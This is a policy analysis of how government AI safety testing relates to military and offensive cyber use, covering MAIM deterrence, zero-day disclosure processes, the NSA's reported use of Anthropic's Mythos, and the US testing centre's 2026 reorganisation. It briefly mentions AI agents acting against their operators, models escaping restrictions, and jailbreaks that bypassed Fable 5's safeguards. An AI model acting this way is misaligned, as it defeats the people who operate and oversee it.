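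*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a related assumption behind plans to stop dangerous AI by force, which is that outsiders can detect some stage of progress early enough to prevent what comes next. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two may be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. They also say that any race to superintelligence would carry the risk of mistaken attacks, and that an opaque race between heavily protected projects would be worse.

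Their reply is only partly convincing. A government that misreads its rival wastes money and perhaps takes more risk if it only spends more on AI, but it may start a war if it has prepared sabotage. MAIM therefore makes good technical judgement much more valuable and the lack of it more dangerous. Government testers can help by measuring what a rival's model can do, which is better evidence than a count of chips. But they can test only the models they can obtain, and a country secretly racing ahead would be unlikely to provide one.

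Deterrence also requires the ability to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks for disabling AI projects, and they recommend using AI for military command and offensive hacking to stay competitive. A government that followed this advice might move its safety testers to offensive work in order to prevent a race, although military cyber commands already have their own hackers. But nobody can consistently support their deterrence scheme, MAIM, and also promise that deeper security expertise in AI will stay defensive.

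The spying is ambiguous too because, as Arnold notes, an agent who steals technical details to gauge a rival's progress can also pass them to developers at home. The rival can't tell how its secrets will be used. It also can't easily tell why a country has started to protect its AI laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that drastic protection against sabotage could look like an escalation, since a country planning a dash for dominance would want that protection. But a country might also want it to keep powerful models from being stolen.

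### Checking an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to formal agreements with inspections, because states that can already threaten each other's projects would prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race. Other writers start with the agreement. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what governments would need to restrain AI if they ever decided to, and describes a plan. States would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. Each state would let the others verify its compliance.

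A fixed limit would soon stop working, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A model that a state trained right at the limit two years after the agreement would therefore be as capable as one that took nine times the permitted computing at the start, at the slow rate, or 3,600 times at the fast rate. Somebody would have to keep checking what models below the limit could do and advise on when to lower it. Dangerous-capability evaluation would be well suited to this.

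Other parts of the job call for skills that a government could lack even if it had an excellent institute for testing models. Inspectors would need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, without exposing the owner's secrets, and to notice tampering with the monitoring equipment. They might also interview researchers to find out whether any of them were working on something forbidden.

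Barnett argues that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, since a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. This strongly supports premise 4, at least for restraint that puts a country at a disadvantage. But he also expects the security establishment to make verification difficult. States may keep AI chips in military data centres and refuse foreign inspectors access to those sites and to classified research programmes. Rivals would then be unable to confirm that a programme did not exist. The agencies with the experts to check an agreement would also control the sites that are hardest to check, so building up their AI work could make an agreement harder to reach.

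Verification therefore helps only governments that want to restrain themselves. Trained inspectors would let those governments act quickly, and a lack of inspectors could give a reluctant government an excuse not to act. Neither point shows that understanding AI makes a government want an agreement.

### Danger, opportunity and the rival's position

The restraint case also depends on better-informed officials being more restrained. But they can be better informed about the dangers of AI, about what it could do for their own country, or about how far a rival has got, and each kind of knowledge can push them in a different direction.

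Evidence of AI's dangers gives the case its best support. An officer who learns that a targeting system fails in unfamiliar conditions has a reason to wait, whatever China is doing. Evidence that AI agents sometimes act against their operators' wishes is also a reason to wait. But a report that terrorists could use a model to build a weapon is a reason to restrict access to the model, which a government could do while racing ahead with its own projects. Even a danger to the builders may not be enough to produce restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warn that rivalry can make leaders accept a higher risk of losing control of AI. An official who understands that risk may still take it if losing to a rival seems worse. The practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed leaned towards caution, but had little confidence that their institutions were ready to act on it.

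Knowledge of **opportunity** usually makes governments less restrained. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that officials should understand where AI is heading so that they can "facilitate the technology’s progress", deregulate in advance and help the country win the AI race. Whittlestone and Clark proposed similar monitoring for the opposite purpose, though their paper allows for both uses. Governments that saw attack tools developing faster than defences could put more money into defence, but monitoring could also give them a "strategic edge" and help them identify strategic AI capabilities to develop. Accurate knowledge of opportunity can still slow a government down when it shows that a product is worse than its seller claimed, which independent testers are well placed to find out.

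How knowledge of **a rival's position** affects restraint depends on what officials believed before. Correcting an overestimate, the mistake mentioned in Premise 2, removes a reason to hurry, while correcting an underestimate adds one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built for much less than its American competitors spent. Arnold cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. With better intelligence, they would have learned sooner that China was closer than they thought, which might have spared them a shock but would hardly have reassured them. To show that accuracy leads to restraint, supporters of the case would have to settle which mistake is more common, a question Belfield left open. In formal models of races, the effect of such information varies with the assumptions.

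A single evaluation, such as the test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, can supply all three kinds of knowledge. An institute can influence which lesson officials take from it by reporting, alongside the success rate, how often the model failed, whether it stayed within its instructions and how easily an operator could stop it.

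## How much of safety testing can be used for attack or military advantage?

How useful safety testing is for attack depends partly on which danger the testers study. Nearly every country has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so a government that used AI to develop them would have to hide the work even from its allies. Most governments do, however, carry out offensive cyber operations, as Jason Healey and Michael Daniel note in *After the Flood* (2026), and the United States was among the earliest and most prolific. An intelligence agency could use a cyber tester's skills immediately, within its existing mission. So if cyber testing turns out to be of little use for attack, testing for other dangers is probably of little use too.

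### Skills, tests and borrowed models

Almost all of the skill involved in elicitation is also useful for attack, because an attacker also has to get the most out of a model. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays a June 2026 Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), helping it use the company's Mythos model and customise it for "specialized applications". That work is much the same as elicitation. But the NSA went to the company that built the model, whose engineers know it better than any outside tester could, so a testing institute is probably not the best place to find people with this skill.

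The tests are less useful for attacks because they leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. The British institute's simulated company network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a spy wants to stay unnoticed for months in a network that nobody has mapped for them. An agency could add defenders and penalties to the British design, but it would be doing most of the difficult work itself. The automatic scoring is probably more useful to an agency, because it wouldn't have to pay experts to watch each attempt.

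Access to the model is the part of safety testing most easily used for attack, because an attacker would want a version without safeguards. The main obstacles are the terms on which the developer lends the model and the developer's power to withdraw it. These matter more than any difference between a tester's job and a hacker's.

### Fix the flaw or keep it

Cyber tests often rely on flaws that the testers planted or already knew about, and they produce a score. When someone points the same model at real software, it may find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. A state that finds one can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign networks. It can't do both for long, because a fix that protects its own citizens also protects those networks.

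The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a zero-day or withhold it ("equities" are the competing interests of different agencies). An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to tell the other agencies. They then have five days to say how either choice would affect their own attacks or defences, and if the agencies can't agree, they vote. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the review board includes the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

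If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year, or within one business day of hearing that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose a partial measure, such as warning selected organisations or limiting how the government uses the flaw. Since 2017 the written default has favoured disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

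Outsiders can't check how well officials follow that default. Nicholas Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, noted that there was little data on the American process, and the government has added very little since. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten reconsidered from earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 the makers then fixed.

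The page also omits the number of flaws the government kept secret. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If that held in 2023, the board kept no more than about four that year. But agencies can skip the review for flaws they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government shared under a formal understanding. The percentage leaves these flaws out, so the government could have a large secret stockpile even if it discloses most of the flaws it reviews.

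Agencies have also failed to follow the process. The process began in 2010, but Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and did so internally. The best-known harm from keeping a flaw secret came in 2017, when hackers used a leaked NSA tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Most of the process is still policy, not law, so a president can change the default after notifying the congressional intelligence committees. Healey said he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing it, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it.

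AI strains a process designed for small numbers of flaws. A board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year can't hold a five-day consultation on each of several thousand. AI should also raise the "collision rate", the chance that somebody else finds the same flaw at about the same time. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND found that flaws in one secret collection generally lasted seven years or more. If China has a model nearly as good as America's, a flaw that an American model finds may last only months. This strengthens the case for fixing it, although an agency might instead hurry to use it while it still works.

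Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change because AI will soon find many more flaws. The US government has announced Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the response to such flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Eric Geller (2026) quotes experts who say the government oversold the programme, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Any such programme needs firm rules about who sees its data, because a central list of unpatched flaws would be as useful to a hacking unit as to a defender.

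Britain's equivalent, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is the defensive arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It said in 2018 that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. Ian Levy, then its technical director, described disclosure as the default in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. He gave two grounds for an exception: an overriding intelligence case, or a risk that disclosure would leave the product's users less secure.

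A technical panel considers each flaw first, and an Equity Board can review the panel's decision. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, from the office of the judge who oversees British surveillance powers (IPCO), says that a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board and that the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee above it. The chief executive also makes the final decision, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. Britain therefore leaves the decision to a cyber-defence official who works for a spy agency, whereas in the United States agencies with offensive and defensive interests vote on it.

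Levy thought this closeness helped the defenders. If the NCSC were separate, he argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but his staff would see fewer of them and have less say in what was done about them. Likewise, an AI testing institute that refuses all contact with the security establishment won't stop it from using AI to hack, and may lose the chance to argue for fixing the flaws the AI finds. But defenders inside a spy agency can still be overruled, and outsiders can't count how often that happens.

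Britain has a better-placed outside check in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who began overseeing the equities process at GCHQ's own request. IPCO's *The Equities Process* dates the legal basis for that role to December 2022. On two visits in 2019, IPCO saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws but asked whether GCHQ was assessing their combined risk over time. That question matters more when AI finds hundreds of flaws, because keeping any one of them secret may look harmless even if keeping them all secret is not. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among the duties the office took on without extra money, and records a budget cut of about 4% for 2025–26.

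Both countries' processes deal with individual flaws but don't settle who may use a model that can find more of them. A government could report every flaw its AI testers found and still let its hackers use the testers' methods to look for others.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA's use of Mythos in 2026 comes closest to a public example of a model moving between defence and attack. The agency protects classified American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a tool it acquires for one job is already available to people doing the other.

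In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 40 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses. The company thought the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model, even though the Pentagon, the agency's parent department, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label followed the company's refusal to let the armed forces use its models for "all lawful purposes", which it feared would include mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos, but most other users were scanning their own systems for flaws.

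The NSA apparently did the same. On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified ..." within hours. The remark spread online as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. The Economist's defence editor later posted that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was red-teaming, in which authorised staff attack their own organisation's networks to find weaknesses, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* explains.

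IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds that Warner was arguing for faster testing of models before release. The NSA has not published its findings, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*. Warner's remark and the official's correction support the conclusion that the NSA used Mythos to test its own networks, but they don't show how well the model performed. Nobody has said publicly which systems it entered, what access the testers gave it initially, or whether defenders were trying to stop it.

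The evidence for offensive use is weaker. People familiar with the arrangement told the Financial Times that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. They expected it to help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with live operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency tried the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's software, and then explored offensive uses, but that it was unclear whether Mythos had played a part in any live operation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the Pentagon's ban did not cover the NSA's use.

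No official statement, document or identified operation has confirmed the offensive use. These reports draw largely on the same newspaper story, so they do little to corroborate one another. The claim is still plausible, because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job and Mythos is good at it.

Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, when a government export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. The agency's red teams had relied on Project Glasswing for authority to use Mythos, according to the official whom The Economist's editor cited. Another source told Defense One that the agency might still have access to earlier versions under prior arrangements. The order interrupted the government's own defensive work, which suggests that its decisions that month did not follow a single plan for military advantage.

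The order in which agencies got the model is more troubling. David DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps protect American networks, received full access to Mythos Preview only in June. The NSA had been using it since April at the latest. If safety were the only consideration, CISA would have been an obvious early recipient, since it has no hacking mission. The delay may have had a more mundane explanation, as CISA was also waiting for clear guidance from the White House.

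None of this reporting describes the US testing centre giving the NSA its staff, tests or pre-release access; the NSA dealt with Anthropic. The episode therefore supports a narrower worry, that an agency with both offensive and defensive missions may use a model for attack soon after getting it for defence. It gives little support to the idea that such an agency needs civilian testers to do so. The testing centre's visible work with the NSA is protective. In October 2026, the NSA announced joint guidance with the centre, CISA and others on preparing for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026).

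The NSA's own hackers have also been gaining prominence. In July, new leaders revived the name Tailored Access Operations for the agency's elite hacking unit as part of a reorganisation (Martin Matishak, 2026, *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*). A testing centre that works closely with the NSA can't assume that the agency's priorities will stay the same.

### What happened in biodefence

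Biologists met this problem long before AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but permits work on protection against them, and the two can look alike, because a country that wants a good vaccine or detector needs to know what an attacker might use. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects that tested the boundary:

- The CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb to learn how it would perform.
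- The Defense Threat Reduction Agency assembled a small production plant from equipment on open sale, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It ran the plant with harmless microbes.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Each project addressed a real defensive question and also reproduced part of what a weapons programme would do. American officials said the treaty allowed the work because its purpose was defensive. Critics replied that the treaty's ban on delivery devices has no exception for defensive research, and that Washington would have called the same projects a violation if a rival had run them. The newspaper also reported that the Bush administration had rejected a new inspection agreement that summer in significant part to keep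 such work secret. This is an early case of the conflict Barnett expects over AI, in which inspections might expose security agencies' secrets.

It is harder to establish what other states inferred from the projects. Rivals were suspicious long before 2001. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed President Nixon had really ended the American weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme after signing the treaty. More recently, Russia has accused American-funded laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine of weapons work. In 2022 it took its complaint about Ukraine to the UN Security Council, which did not support its call for an investigation. Such accusations may be propaganda more than sincere belief. There is no well-known case of a state starting a weapons programme because of the 2001 revelations,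 so the clearest harm from the projects was to inspection.

A foreign government could draw similar conclusions from AI testing. It would see American or British officials measuring how well a model can take over networks, sometimes in classified settings and alongside intelligence staff, and would have to guess their purpose.

The comparison is limited, though, because the biodefence researchers had to make the dangerous things they studied, while AI testers usually study systems that a company has already built.

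### What carries over badly

Government testers measure models that other people have trained. Building a frontier model requires people who can prepare enormous amounts of data, keep thousands of processors working together for weeks and work out why a training run has gone wrong. A tester can spend years at an institute without doing any of this. Some of the British institute's staff learned these skills at AI companies before they became testers, and a national AGI project might well want them, mainly for that earlier experience. Testers sometimes train an existing model further on a narrow task, but that experience is more useful to an agency adapting a model it has bought than to a state trying to build its own.

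Tests of misaligned behaviour, which look for signs that a model deceives people or goes beyond its instructions, offer less military advantage than tests of hacking ability. They show an army what might go wrong with a system but give it no new way to attack. They still have some military value because armies want models that follow orders. Publishing the methods would help rival armies in the same way, which would be welcome because it would mean fewer accidents on both sides.

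Testing a model's safeguards can reveal ways around its refusals. Criminals could use these methods, and so could a state that wanted to misuse a foreign company's product. The methods have much less offensive value for the tester's own government, because an agency that can obtain a version with no safeguards doesn't need to defeat them.

In October 2026, the US testing centre helped the data company Scale AI produce DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that seems at first to be purely protective. They worked under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The benchmark's 600 questions cover chemistry that people could use for good or ill, such as how to carry out a process that would work for a harmless material or a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem aims to measure how much a model helps its user and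 where its safeguards fall short.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. Models often identified a question's harmful uses and answered it anyway. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, though a sensible safeguard would make them refuse more in those cases. These results fit the protective description well, because a developer can use them to improve a model's refusals and it's hard to see what an army would do with them.

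The accuracy scores are less clearly protective. Models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The scores rank the models by how much they know about sensitive chemistry, which would be useful both to a weapons laboratory choosing a model and to a laboratory that develops antidotes. Scale keeps the questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to improve a model's chemistry by training on them. A good score falls well short of showing that a model could help someone make a weapon in practice.

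DualChem's content is therefore dual-use, though its most likely uses are protective. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023 and has promised by treaty not to make more, so its armed forces have little legitimate use for a model that is good at making them. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government chose chemistry and that the company could build similar tests "across any domains that they care about". If officials asked for a test on breaking into computer networks, Scale could use much the same methods, and the American military would have an obvious use for the results.

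## What has happened to the American testing centre

The US testing centre has had three names since 2023, and its political superiors have changed its instructions almost as often. In June 2026 they gave much of its work to other agencies. The centre still tests frontier models, but it has stopped publishing its evaluations and has had no permanent director since July.

### From TRAINS to the May 2026 agreements

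The centre's ties to the security establishment began under President Biden. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, or TRAINS, which it chairs. The taskforce included the Defense Department, the NSA, the national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its members agreed to work together on developing tests and running risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

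NIST set up the taskforce to maintain American leadership in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology, so officials were already talking about competition before Donald Trump returned to office. The taskforce's subjects ranged from nuclear and biological dangers to "conventional military capabilities". That phrase could mean checking whether a model would help an enemy design a missile or finding out which model would best help an American engineer design one, and the announcement doesn't make clear which.

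Three months later the centre seemed likely to lose most of its staff. Axios (2025) reported that the new administration was targeting it in mass firings of recently hired employees. Vice President J.D. Vance had just told a summit in Paris, to which the centre's employees were not invited, that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". By March the centre had escaped the cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to objections in Congress, support from technology companies and the staff's technical skills.

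In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, re-established the centre as CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the change as a turn towards "innovation" and away from "safety". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the centre's mandate has been reoriented around national security and that private evaluators have begun to shift in the same direction. Both descriptions fit Lutnick's instructions, which made assessing foreign AI one of the centre's formal tasks.

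The renamed centre continued to test AI, although many people had expected it to promote the technology instead. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reported serious security weaknesses, and it publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones. When the centre warns of flaws in a Chinese model, the same test protects businesses that might have used the model and helps American companies sell theirs.

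In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director, but he was out after four days. The department changed its mind while Burns was still being brought on board, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, attributed the decision to the White House realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. If that is right, the centre lost a director with scarce technical experience because of a political quarrel. An administration set on exploiting the testers' skills would have had a good reason to keep him.

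Under his replacement, Chris Fall, the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It had already renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. NIST called the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change from an earlier policy of trying to beat China through rapid innovation without guardrails.

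The spy agencies also had support in Congress. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that month that it would be "insane" for them not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence. He also wanted the Commerce Department to keep a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Four weeks after the agreements, the president signed an order that gave the agencies much more than it gave Commerce.

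### Executive Order 14409

Trump had postponed the order in May, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). An earlier draft reportedly let the government review a model for 90 days before release, but the version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30. People who fear a race predict that leaders will cite a rival to justify weakening safety measures, and the delay is a clear example. But Trump was concerned that testing would slow American companies down, which is different from wanting to use the tests for attack.

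Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. It tells officials to protect military and civilian networks, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The part on frontier models, whose text is in the Federal Register, sets up the following process:

1. Officials design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Such a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
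3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

A developer can also ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. The order divides the work as follows ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department).

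| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the voluntary scheme | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce | Consulted through the head of NIST |
| Decide whether a model is "covered" | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War | None stated |
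| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | None stated |

The order does not mention the testing centre, although the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Some officials complained that the president had assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

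The president's order also narrows what counts as dangerous, because only skill at hacking can make a model "covered". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The centre can still test for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but the order doesn't require anyone to do so.

The NSA director now has the authority to define what counts as a dangerous model, using tests that the public cannot see. But designating a model doesn't allow the NSA to seize it, delay it or demand a copy, and a developer can refuse to take part. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and that the order cites none.

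Treasury's leading role suggests that banks were a large part of the administration's concern. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had spoken to the White House chief of staff about how Anthropic's Mythos might affect the financial sector. Bessent was also in a dispute with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who thought Treasury had become too involved. The centre may therefore have lost some of its role to officials who were competing with one another and had no plan to put its work under military control.

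### The memorandum on military and intelligence use

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum for the security establishment, published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay", share data and models, and study foreign AI more closely. This is racing, since the stated purpose of faster deployment is to stay ahead of rivals.

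The memorandum gives the testing centre no part in this. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, including the secretaries of State and the Treasury, but not to the Commerce secretary. The NSA's director, the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence must draw up standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The memorandum also cancelled Biden's memorandum on AI, under which the centre had set up the TRAINS taskforce, without specifying what should happen to the taskforce.

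Some of the memorandum's provisions look more cautious. Agencies must test the reliability and security of the AI they adopt, may not use it for unlawful surveillance, and should fund research into making it easier to control. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) describes the memorandum and the June order together as a "more cautious, custodial stance". He attributes the shift partly to evidence that advanced models had escaped their restrictions and partly to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

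Klare's reading is fair on testing. But he also counts protection against contractors "with their own agendas" among the guardrails, and that provision could remove one of the main obstacles to using a borrowed model for attack, the developer's ability to withdraw it. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that their personnel depend on, or prevent its use. The rule covers systems that agencies rely on for their missions, so it may not apply to models lent for testing. It would matter a great deal if an agency tested a model and then kept it for operations.

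### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies. The White House did not explain the decision to the newspaper, but its spokeswoman said that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

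There was a case for briefly pausing publication. Officials were deciding which test results to classify, amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a published report might have revealed something they later wanted to keep secret. This case weakened once they had finished designing the tests in August, yet the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

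Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt. In a letter dated 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish again as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests, and that the DeepSeek evaluation had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the agency and the centre to work together. He also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers, but the order gives that choice to Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly.

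The letter makes the halt harder to explain as a move in a race with China. Budd wanted America to win that race and thought publication would help. By silencing the centre, the administration gave up a credible source of bad news about Chinese models. The public also lost the centre's own account of how dangerous the leading American models are, though its work with other bodies remained visible. The British institute recorded the joint test of Kimi K3 in July, and in October the centre was a partner in the NSA's guidance on AI incidents and in Scale AI's chemistry benchmark.

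### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, had extra safeguards and had been released only a few days earlier. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

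*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports several reasons given by administration officials. The day before, Amazon's chief executive had phoned Bessent to warn that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Some weeks earlier, the White House had also learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. Officials thought Anthropic had not taken the June order seriously. "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied," one of them said.

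Anthropic disputed most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive did not specify the security concern, and that the company had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The statement adds that the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the foreign organisation, a telecom company, without any threat of export controls.

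Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that customers got both models back the next day. By then, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). OpenAI released it to the public in July.

These restrictions were arguably a form of restraint. They kept top American products off the market, which a government intent on winning a race might have refused to do. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory. The directive may also have slowed Anthropic's research for 18 days, because it locked the company's foreign employees out of its newest models.

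But officials were worried about who could use the models. They did not tell Anthropic or OpenAI to stop building more powerful ones, and a week before the directive the president had ordered his own agencies to adopt such models faster. A government can keep a technology from foreigners and criminals while building more of it for itself. The restrictions reduced the risk of misuse for a few weeks but did little to reduce the risks of a race to develop more powerful models.

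They are also poor evidence that expertise leads to restraint. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold. The newsletter could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personality clashes. According to Anthropic, the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, then acted on a report of one narrow jailbreak. The directive came from the centre's parent department, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone consulted the centre first.

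The episode did make the government's testing scheme more powerful. A company that has seen a rival lose its best products overnight may be reluctant to refuse a request for early access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls turned the scheme into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The June order still bans mandatory licensing, but the ban covers only that order's section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department imposed the controls under an export law.

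### An unpublished framework and the NSA's wish for "all" models

The centre lost its director again on 20 July, when Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

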